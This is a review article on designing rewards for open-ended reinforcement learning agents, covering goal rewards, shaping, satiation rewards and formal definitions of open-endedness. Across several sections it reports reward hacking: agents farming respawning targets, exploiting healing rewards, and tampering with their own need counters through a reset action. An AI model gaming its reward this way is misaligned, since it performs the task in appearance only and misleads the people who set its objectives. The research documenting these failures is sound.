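# Reward design for open-ended learning agents: satisfaction, novelty and challenge

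## Rewards, open-ended learning and what it means for an agent to stay engaged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent observes an environment, acts in it and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Usually the designer has one task in mind, such as winning a game, and learning levels off once the agent does it well. An open-ended learning agent has no final task. Its designers want it to keep acquiring abilities for as long as it runs, so they need a reward that still leaves it something to learn after each success. Researchers have based such rewards on completed goals, satisfied needs, novelty, surprise, improvement and difficulty. These rewards differ most in what happens after the agent achieves what they reward.

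### How an agent learns from reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves, partly by chance, to the next state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

A good policy looks beyond the next reward to the return, the sum of all future rewards. Most agents discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

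return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Designers can also use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or the long-run average per step. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, treat each of these as a separate objective, and the choice matters a lot for an agent that never stops. With this discount factor, a single immediate reward of 1,000 is worth more than the endless stream of ones, but it adds nothing to the long-run average.

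The agent does not know its future return, so it learns a guess, the value estimate. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state s and action a. Suppose that action a in state s has just brought reward r and led to state s′. The agent computes

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions b open to it in s′, and then adds a small fraction of δ to Q(s, a). The quantity δ is the reward prediction error: the difference between what the agent received, including the value of where it ended up, and what it had estimated. For the endless stream of ones the estimate climbs towards 100, and there the error vanishes, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. Reward keeps arriving, but the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

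Task reward, which many authors call extrinsic, is given for doing what the designer wants. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or internal state, for instance from how unfamiliar an observation is. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, also requires that the agent be able to compute this reward from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. The learning algorithm works the same way with both kinds. Either can serve as the reward r in the update, and many agents learn from a weighted sum of the two.

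### Defining success and steering towards it

A reward defines what counts as success and steers learning toward it, two roles that are easy to confuse. Engineers ordinarily write one function to do both. Animals are different. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), the ultimate source of their motivation is evolution, but no animal ever receives evolution's measure of success as a signal.

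Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into the optimal reward framework. It has a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life by the outside standard, and a separate reward function r, from which the agent learns. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the fittest learners on average over a range of environments:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

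where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random. Nothing in the formula requires r* to resemble F.

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward function often did not match the measure of fitness. One simulated agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst, although water did not directly contribute to fitness. The size of the penalty mattered, because when a reward function made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent drank and did not eat often enough.

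*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reported a far larger gap the following year, in a foraging task. The agent could not sense where the food was, and its model of the world wrongly predicted food in places where it had eaten before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and had an average fitness of 1.1 over 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random. The best reward in the search put a small weight on eating and a large one on actions the agent had not recently taken from its current position. An agent with this reward scored 408.7. The paper concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness.

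An agent can sometimes achieve its designer's goal better by pursuing a different reward, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace this to the agent's limits. They varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan in a world where food was never more than eight steps of planning away. When the agent planned eight steps or more, no other reward improved on the designer's own. An agent that could not plan at all acted randomly under any reward. In between, a separate reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would. They conjecture that the benefit always disappears for an agent without limits, though every practical agent has some.

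This is in tension with well-known textbook advice from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. The 2010 paper, which Barto co-wrote, still endorses that advice for rewards written by hand, because agents so often learn to collect a subgoal's reward and never reach the goal. It justifies departing from the advice when the reward is found by extensive search, but a search can only select for what it includes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched over twelve numbers that set how much an agent gained from simple events such as picking up an object. On a task outside the search, the selected reward beat task reward alone, but agents solved the task in only 4 of 20 training runs with it, compared with 20 of 20 with a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand around that task's key and locked door. Metoyer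 then retrained the agent on one of the original tasks with an added action that reset its internal needs and so gave an immediate reward. Average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. No environment in the search had included such an action, so the search could not select against rewards that were vulnerable to it.

The framework is also harder to apply to open-ended learning, which has no final task whose score could serve as F. Most existing agents avoid this problem by using the steering signal as the measure of success too. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in earlier open-ended systems an engineered quantity, such as prediction error or novelty, still determines what counts as progress. An agent that maximises novelty is then successful by definition, whatever it has learned. Viteri and colleagues avoid this circularity by judging policies on the evidence the policies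 gather about the world, and they show that maximising an intrinsic reward need not yield the most informative experience available. Open-ended learning itself would be a broader standard, if it could be defined precisely.

### Three definitions of open-ended learning

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) complained that "open-ended learning" usually stood for a bundle of properties, such as autonomy and abstraction, and tried to isolate the one that mattered. On their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any point in time, it eventually generates something new from that observer's perspective, such as a goal, a policy or a whole learning problem. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things, which excludes an agent that switches forever among a fixed set of old policies.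 An earlier definition of continual learning by David Abel and colleagues had allowed such an agent.

The definition by Sigaud and colleagues excludes little else. An agent whose goal is to count to N, for ever larger N, qualifies, and so does one that aims for higher and higher speeds that approach its physical maximum. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge both cases and suggest that a demanding observer might insist on something "interestingly new", or on the agent generating new spaces of goals as well as new goals within one space. They also concede that their definition does not require performance to improve.

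Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the observer's perspective precise by giving the observer a model that learns. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, and ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. Two conditions must hold:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With its knowledge frozen at time t, the observer always meets something harder to predict further on.
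- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history makes the same artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise illustrates how the 2024 definition is more precise. The television meets the definition of Sigaud and colleagues indefinitely if the observer counts every unseen picture as new. It fails the 2024 definition because the observer soon learns the overall distribution of the noise, after which no picture is less predictable than any other. A television that jumps between arbitrary, unrelated channels also fails the 2024 definition, because although it brings novelty, past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

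Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would find nothing new. The length of observation matters for AdA, a 2023 DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended.

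Neither definition depends on whether the agent gets better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* and base their own definition on performance. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward whose average depends on the action and on unknown facts θ about the environment. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that the choice of action must carry for expected reward to reach ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. This means that performance must keep improving in a way that continually requires new knowledge.

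Most familiar bandits fail this test. A machine with ten buttons fails because specifying the best button takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whatever else the agent could learn about the machine. A machine with infinitely many buttons also fails if their average rewards are independent of each other, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It has an endless list of items with hidden values, most of them negative. Each action selects a finite set of items, and the reward is their total value plus noise. An agent that considers only a fixed number of items reaches a ceiling. An agent that considers the whole list at once selects so many bad items that its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that widens its list on a suitable schedule keeps improving. A variant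 with rewards of only 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so rewards don't have to be unbounded.

This is the most demanding and the narrowest of the definitions. So far it covers only bandits, which have no changing states, and it assumes a reward that defines better performance, which an agent without a final task lacks. Its central requirement, that learning should show in what the agent can do, is still worth keeping.

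### Staying engaged

An agent stays engaged as long as it keeps acquiring new behaviour or competence. Engagement in this sense does not refer to holding human users' attention, and activity alone does not qualify. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training agents against ever-changing challenges, notes that agents in a fixed environment stop learning new strategies once their learning curve flattens, although they may keep playing and scoring indefinitely. Researchers measure engagement in several ways, including counting newly mastered goals and testing agents on unseen tasks.

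A reward can stop driving an agent once the agent reaches its goal. For example, a reward given only for the first arrival at a place provides no incentive afterwards. Rewards for novelty and surprise fade as their target becomes familiar, because they compare each observation with the agent's growing experience. Psychologists call the waning response to a harmless, repeated stimulus habituation, and the term also describes a reward that shrinks as the agent comes to expect it. A reward for improvement stops once the agent has mastered its task, even if the agent still performs the task perfectly every time.

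*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that an agent generally cannot find a single fixed policy that is optimal when intrinsic rewards change over time, as they do when they fade in this way. That is a nuisance for an engineer who wants a finished controller, but open-ended learning nearly requires rewards that fade. An agent can get stuck in one spot if its reward never fades, and it sits idle if the reward vanishes altogether. The reward therefore has to run out for each thing the agent has learned and still be available somewhere else.

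### Four activities

A small example shows how different rewards handle this. At each step, an agent can use any one of four things. It can switch between them without penalty, and the steps continue indefinitely.

| Activity | What happens at each use | What there is to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser | It pays a task reward of 1 | That it always pays |
| Lock | It opens with probability n/100 on the agent's nth try, and always from the 100th try on | How to open it |
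| Noise screen | It shows a fresh random pattern | The overall statistics of the noise, never the next pattern |
| Puzzle | The attempt fails, because no solution exists | That attempts fail |

Only the dispenser gives task reward, so the designer must add another reward to draw the agent to the lock, the screen or the puzzle. To model practice, the lock's success rate rises with repeated tries, from 1% on the first to 50% on the fiftieth, with about fifty openings on average in the first hundred tries. The agent knows none of this at the start, including that the puzzle can't be solved.

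The lock is the only one of the four with a skill that improves with practice, and after a hundred tries the agent has nothing more to learn from it. No reward could keep the agent engaged forever in a world this limited. But the reward determines whether the agent goes to the lock, whether it stays long enough to master it, and where it goes next.

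## Rewards for completing a goal, and what the agent does afterwards

The simplest way to get an agent to complete a goal is to reward it for doing so. The designer picks a set of states that count as success, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step that ends in one of them and 0 on every other step. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes the current goal as an input alongside the observation, and the reward depends on that goal, so a single agent can learn to reach many goals.

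*A tale of two goals* (2025) defines the reward in this way and points out its main practical difficulty, which is that an untrained agent rarely or never reaches its goal and so has almost nothing to learn from. A common remedy is hindsight relabelling, which replaces the goal in a recorded attempt with one that the agent reached later in that attempt. For example, an agent that set out for the kitchen and ended up in the hall can still learn how to get to the hall.

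### A reward that never runs out

Under this definition, the reward doesn't depend on how often the agent has already completed the goal. If the goal is to use the dispenser, the ten-thousandth use gives a reward of 1, just as the first did, and with γ = 0.99 staying there forever still gives a discounted return of 100. An agent that maximises return therefore stays, even though it has nothing more to learn there, because it chooses actions by their estimated value and not by how much they surprise it.

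Changing the size of the reward does not help, because no fixed reward per opening makes the agent both master the lock and then move on. Suppose each opening gives a reward of 1. An agent that starts as a beginner and stays at the lock has an expected return of about 63, because early failures reduce the total. The dispenser's return is 100, so an agent that knew both figures would never practise. If each opening gives 2, the beginner's expected return at the lock rises to about 127, and the agent does practise. But once it has mastered the lock, its return there is 200, so it never leaves.

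An agent that can't stay in a rewarding state can often leave it and come back. Farming means collecting a reward repeatedly through a cycle of actions that serves no purpose. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a trained agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

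DeepMind (2020) classed these points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes the final goal easier to learn. However, the points were the game's own score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect finishing the race, and nobody had added them to make learning easier. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way* that a designer cannot judge a reward function separately from its environment. Rewarding an agent for items along a path is a sensible way to lead it down the path, unless the items reappear. They also describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields regrow, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemies off.

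More recent agents do the same. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of a long role-playing game. One reward was proportional to the health that the agent's team regained, with no matching penalty for health lost, so an agent could keep gaining reward by repeatedly losing and regaining health. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone in 94% of episodes but never reached the second, which Pleines and colleagues attribute to the agents exploiting the healing reward. Other versions of the agent reached the second milestone in 53% to 93% of episodes.

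*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents in the same game paced between two tiles to collect a small reward for movement, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports agents farming pick-ups in a small grid world. After Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating actions, the share of episodes with heavy looping fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. Their measure of looping counted much the same patterns that the penalties targeted, so the drop shows that the agents avoided those patterns, not that they learned more of the game.

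### Ending the episode at success

The crudest remedy is to end the episode (a single attempt, after which the environment resets) as soon as the agent succeeds. The agent then collects the reward at most once per attempt. Discounting gives it an incentive to succeed sooner, but it has no incentive to take into account what happens afterwards.

An agent trained only to reach a goal quickly may fail to stay there. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to minimise the time to first arrival, which treats the episode as over at the goal. They then ran each test for 1,000 steps and measured whether the robot ever arrived and how long it spent at the goal. A humanoid with a 32-layer network reached its target every time but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at full speed and fell over. A robot arm that had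 to push a cube to a target got it there in about 90% of attempts, but hit it so hard that it shot past. A four-legged robot, which is more stable, also overshot, but it turned round and spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps at its goal.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then counted a goal as reached only if the agent stayed there for a set number of consecutive steps. When they required 32 steps, the humanoid learned to slow down as it approached, and it spent nearly 600 steps at the target. This behavior suits a robot that has to stand in one place, but it brings back the original problem for an open-ended agent, which learns little from standing still once it can balance.

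Ending the episode on success can also discourage the agent from succeeding. If opening the lock ends the episode, the agent gives up everything it could still have earned at the dispenser, and a modest bonus won't make up for that. Pleines and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. Their episodes started with a budget of 10,240 steps, and each completed event, such as an important battle, added 2,048 more. The main purpose was to keep the parallel copies of the game from resetting at the same moment, which would have filled training with similar experience and risked the agent forgetting what it had learned. The rule also gives a successful agent more time to attempt something else, as long as there are events left to complete.

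### Paying for each goal once

A designer can instead let the episode continue but reward each goal only once. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. The goal counts as complete only after the hand has held the object within tolerance for 20 steps in a row. The hand gets a completion bonus only at the first step that meets this condition, so it can't earn the bonus again by staying at the target or by leaving and returning.

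*TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole procedures in laboratory robotics, such as moving a tube from a rack into a centrifuge. A ledger records which events have already earned credit and the furthest valid progress so far. Each event earns credit only once, and only after the steps that must come before it. Within a stage, a robot earns credit only for getting further than before, so pulling a tube out and pushing it back to the same depth earns nothing. On five real tasks, robots with these rewards succeeded in 92% of their last ten attempts on average, compared with 44% for a similar method that rewarded only the final outcome. Starting from a policy trained in simulation raised the average to 98%. The comparison with final-outcome rewards supports rewarding intermediate steps, but Sun and colleagues did not report results for the same rewards without the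 ledger.

A rule that rewards each goal only once can apply per episode or over the agent's lifetime. A per-episode rule keeps the agent practising its skills, but also gives it a reason to work through the same list of goals every time. Under a lifetime rule, the agent has no reason to repeat a goal and may stop practising too soon. Suppose the first opening of the lock earns a bonus large enough to draw the agent away from the dispenser. The agent first opens the lock after about 12 tries on average, when it still succeeds only about 12% of the time. It then goes back to the dispenser with most of the skill unlearned. Requiring 20 openings in a row would keep it at the lock for much longer, but the designer would have to know in advance what counts as mastery.

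A reward given only once is also hard to learn from. If each Q-learning update corrects a tenth of the prediction error, a single reward of 1 raises a value estimate from 0 to 0.1, and every later visit without a reward lowers it towards 0. An agent that reached the goal by luck may therefore never learn to reach it on purpose.

### Remembering which rewards are spent

When a goal is rewarded only once, the same action in the same place can earn a reward at one moment and nothing later. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 the first time it passes through a doorway in an episode and nothing afterwards, and it passes through five times. If the agent can't tell the first pass from the others, it learns a single estimate of the immediate reward, close to the average of 2. That is too low for the first pass and too high for the later ones. The Markov decision process assumes that the current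 state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the state has to include a record of the rewards already given.

The usual solution is to put that record in the agent's observation. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a list of completed events and a map of nearby tiles it had already visited. Mudireddy and Patibandla tested such a map by training one agent with it and one without, for 300,000 steps each. The agent with the map visited an average of 48.1 distinct positions per episode and covered 41% of the starting town, compared with 34.2 positions and 12% for the agent without it.

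In the robots trained by Sun and colleagues, the part of the system that estimates value receives the ledger, but the policy sees only ordinary observations, including camera images. That can work when progress is visible, since a tube in a centrifuge looks different from a tube in a rack. It would fail in an environment where nothing observable shows that a reward has already been collected. A once-per-lifetime rule is even harder to support, because the record must persist through every reset and grow with every new goal.

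### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Another remedy lets the agent earn the same reward repeatedly but subtracts that reward whenever the agent retreats. *Into My Arms* (2026), a study of robots that carry objects and people, first rewarded precise placement at every step. The agent rushed to the goal so that it could collect rewards for longer, and its precision suffered. The study then rewarded only the change in precision since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final precision minus the starting precision, whatever the agent did in between.

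Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out the general form of this idea, potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is typically higher nearer the goal. Each move from s to s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper describe a cyclist who moves back and forth along a row of states, losing 1 per step and earning 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. A round trip therefore earns 1, so the cyclist earns more by shuttling forever than by finishing. The same problem arose in an earlier experiment with a simulated bicycle, where the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal, received no penalty for driving away and learned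 to ride in circles. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the cyclist's row, a step back loses 4 and the round trip loses 2, as it would without shaping.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle add up to zero, because the agent gains each state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. With discounting, the terms cancel along the whole path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

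γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. If the episode ends, the leftover term would favour some endings over others, so designers set the potential to zero in the final state. Sun and colleagues do this, as does *Event2Reward* (2026), which uses predicted progress on a task as the potential.

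According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, no other form of added reward carries this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee also limits what shaping can do for open-ended learning, because if staying at the dispenser was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same learning updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates include the potentials, so shaping in effect gives the agent a head start. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on the rest of the set-up, including the initial value estimates and the task rewards. Shaping can help an agent find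 a goal sooner without adding a reason to farm it, but it doesn't give the agent a new reason to leave afterwards.

### Replacing the reward function after each success

The most direct way to move an agent on is to change what it is rewarded for. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, automated this with a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a reward. Their method repeats four steps:

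1. The agent learns a policy that reaches states the current network rewards.
2. The agent runs this policy and stores the states it visits as negative examples.
3. From where the policy leaves off, the agent takes random actions for a fixed number of steps and stores the states it reaches as positive examples.
4. The network trains to output a positive value a for the positive examples and −a for the negative ones, including those from all earlier rounds. The agent then starts learning a new policy from the new rewards, with negative outputs raised to zero.

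The new reward is for something just beyond what the agent can already do, and the stored negative examples make the network less likely to reward old achievements again. Within a round, the agent can keep collecting the reward indefinitely, as it can with the dispenser. In one experiment, Meier and Mujika reset the environment every 500 steps because an agent that has reached a rewarding state "can stay there forever".

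The new tasks soon become too hard to learn from scratch, so each agent inherits its predecessor's value estimates and most of its policy network, and begins each attempt by following the old policy for a random number of steps. The full method reached the far corner of a maze after roughly 40 rounds, whereas a random walk would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes to get there. Meier and Mujika also removed the three forms of inheritance one at a time and trained agents on the same sequence of rewards. These agents got stuck after 19 to 29 reward functions on average, while agents with all three solved the whole sequence.

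The method also worked in richer environments. One of the 50 skills that a simulated humanoid learned without any task reward scored about 9,100 on the environment's standard running task. An agent trained directly on that task needed about 55 million steps to reach the same score. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned a few hundred skills and eventually collected a key, opened a door and visited four rooms.

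New rewards did not always teach useful behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to lose all its spare lives, because random actions lose lives easily. Once the counter reached zero, every later positive example showed zero lives, so Meier and Mujika had to remove the counter from the image. Since each reward function is based on the latest policy, the search follows a single path, and the agent explored only one of the first room's two exits. It could also get stuck where turning back was difficult. Learning a new policy for every round took most of the computing time.

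### Who supplies the next goal

All the other remedies rely on goals that somebody has already chosen. The event rewards of Pleines and colleagues stop when the agent has completed every event in the game, and their milestones cover only about 20% of the game. *DISCOVER* (2025) chooses intermediate goals automatically, but it evaluates the agent on a single given target goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches that target. Hindsight relabelling creates goals without a designer, but only from states the agent has already reached.

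Meier and Mujika's agent generates its own goals by acting at random at the edge of its abilities. It doesn't need a list of goals, but it also has no way to tell which ones are worth learning, as the lost lives show. Language-model agents that set their own goals sometimes choose ones they have already solved, even though they know more. A rule that generates goals forever may also produce only trivial ones, such as counting to ever larger numbers, an example discussed by Sigaud and colleagues. To replace the designer, the agent needs a way to choose among possible goals, such as by how unfamiliar they are, how fast it is improving at them or how often it succeeds.

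A designer can also keep the agent from running out of goals by rewarding the agent again when it repeats old goals after a delay. The agent then always has something to do, though it may not learn anything new.

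## Rewards that fade when a need is satisfied

A hungry animal finds a meal rewarding and a second meal straight afterwards much less so, but its appetite returns a few hours later and it seeks food again. A satiation reward works similarly for an artificial agent with internal needs that grow over time. The agent earns reward for relieving these needs, then earns nothing more until they have grown again. Researchers call this approach homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the biological term for the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar.

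### From needs to reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the theory to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal level. If hᵢ is the distance of quantity i from its set point, the animal's overall drive is

D(h) = (h₁ⁿ + h₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

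where n and m are constants. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

A step that increases the drive therefore earns a negative reward.

The simplest case has one need and D = h². Suppose the need starts at h = 0.5. Relieving it completely gives a reward of 0.5² − 0² = 0.25, and repeating the action immediately gives 0. If the need then grows by 0.05 per step, it returns to 0.5 after ten steps, and the agent loses a total of 0.25 along the way. The total reward over the full cycle is therefore zero, however quickly the need grows.

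Because h is squared, the same amount of relief earns more when the need is greater. Reducing h by 0.1 earns 0.09 when it starts at 0.5, but only 0.03 when it starts at 0.2. If the quantity can overshoot its set point, too much relief lowers the reward. An agent that needs 0.5 units of food and eats 0.8 ends up 0.3 units past the set point, and earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 instead of 0.25. When n > m > 1, a strong need also reduces the reward for relieving other needs, as when hunger keeps someone from playing chess (Keramati and Gutkin's example).

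### Why the total reward has a cap

Over several steps, the drive after one step is the drive before the next, so the intermediate values cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Since the drive is never negative, the total reward can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. This holds however many times the agent relieves its needs, because the negative reward it receives while a need grows back cancels the reward for relieving it again.

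With a discount factor γ below 1, the values no longer cancel completely. For an agent that runs forever with bounded needs, collecting the terms in each D gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The subtracted terms are never negative, so the total discounted reward still cannot exceed D₀. The formula also implies that the agent should keep its needs low from the first step onwards. Keramati and Gutkin used it to prove that maximising discounted reward is the same as minimising discounted deviation from the set points. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last drives, so an agent could let its needs reach dangerous levels without losing reward, as long as it recovered by the end. In this case, the reward is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential. With discounting, the reward lacks the factor γ that shaping requires, so it can change which policy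 is best.

An agent with this reward learns to stay near its set points. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that could raise or lower one internal quantity by a unit at a time. The agents started 30 units from the set point, and the average level across agents settled there. This behavior suits body temperature regulation, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to feeding. However, the reward gives an open-ended agent no reason to seek new situations, because it only encourages returning to the set points.

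### A need to open the lock

In the example of the four activities, suppose the designer adds a need that grows by 0.01 per step, up to a maximum of 1, and resets to 0 when the agent opens the lock. With D = h² and γ = 0.99, the return is only 1 lower if the need is always at 1 than if it is always at 0, and the dispenser gives that much in a single step.

An agent at the dispenser therefore wouldn't leave to open the lock, even if it had mastered it. It would give up one dispenser reward to open the lock. It would get 1 for satisfying the need but lose about half of that, after discounting, as the need grew back, so it would gain about 0.48 net. The designer would have to multiply the satiation reward by more than 2.1 to make the trip worthwhile. A beginner opens the lock on only 1% of tries, so if it considers only its next try, the multiplier has to exceed 210.

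With a multiplier that large, the need brings the agent back after each success until practice has made it an expert, which a once-per-lifetime bonus can't do. But the need keeps growing back after that, so the agent continues to visit a lock from which it can learn nothing more. A need for unfamiliar pictures would likewise keep sending the agent to the noise screen, although only as often as the need grew back.

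### Ways around satiety

The cap holds only if all the reward comes from changes in drive. Keramati and Gutkin modelled overeating by adding a fixed reward T for very palatable food, whatever the animal's state. With D = h² and portions of size K, this is equivalent to moving the set point by T/(2K). The simulated animals ate past their real set point and stayed there. The fixed reward also removes the cap, because each cycle of eating and getting hungry again now earns T.

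An agent can also get around satiety by relieving a need without doing what normally relieves it. In a 1969 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates relief from taste and other sensations, and bases the reward on that estimate. In their model, an animal would get no reward for relief it couldn't sense. The estimate can also be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. A software agent's reward, by contrast, usually depends directly on the numbers that represent its needs, so it can get reward from any action that changes those numbers.

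### Giving the agent a reset action

Metoyer tested such an action in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using two small grid worlds from MiniGrid, a standard collection of test environments. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The task reward is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for failure.

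The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Keramati and Gutkin had left open how to extend their theory to rewards such as novelty, which the body has no known system for regulating. Metoyer assumed a need for novelty. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. Seeing a new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door reduced the corresponding need by up to 1.

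The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. Each seed ran for two million training steps and counted as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. Some runs included an action whose only effect was to set all three needs to zero. Using this action is tampering, because the agent changes an input to its reward without doing anything the reward was meant to encourage.

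Metoyer trained DoorKey agents at two rates of need growth, with and without advantage normalisation. Advantages are estimates of how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and normalisation, a common option, rescales them within each small batch of experience.

| Need growth per step | Advantage normalisation | Seeds solved without the reset action | Seeds solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
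| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 seeds without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. They solved KeyCorridor in 20 of 20 seeds without it and in 0 of 20 with it. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training, and had expected 6 of 20 for KeyCorridor with the reset action. Of his 23 hypotheses across four rounds, 9 were unsupported. He published cryptographic fingerprints of the later prediction files, but outsiders cannot independently confirm when he wrote them.

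With a reset action available, the satiation reward was worse than no extra reward. On the same 20 DoorKey seeds, with normalisation on, agents solved 11 with task reward alone, 20 with the satiation reward added at the slower growth rate, and 1 with the reset action added as well. In KeyCorridor, task reward alone was enough in all 20 seeds. With normalisation off, agents never learned DoorKey from task reward alone, so that setting offers no useful comparison.

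### Why the reward is not to blame

The cap rules out the obvious explanation that resetting needs earned more than solving the task. An episode without success earns no task reward, so its return can't exceed 0.75, however often the agent resets its needs. The shortest solution in DoorKey took a median of 17 steps. With γ = 0.99, the task reward for a solution of that length has a discounted value of about 0.83 at the start of the episode, which exceeds the cap even before adding the reward for needs relieved along the way.

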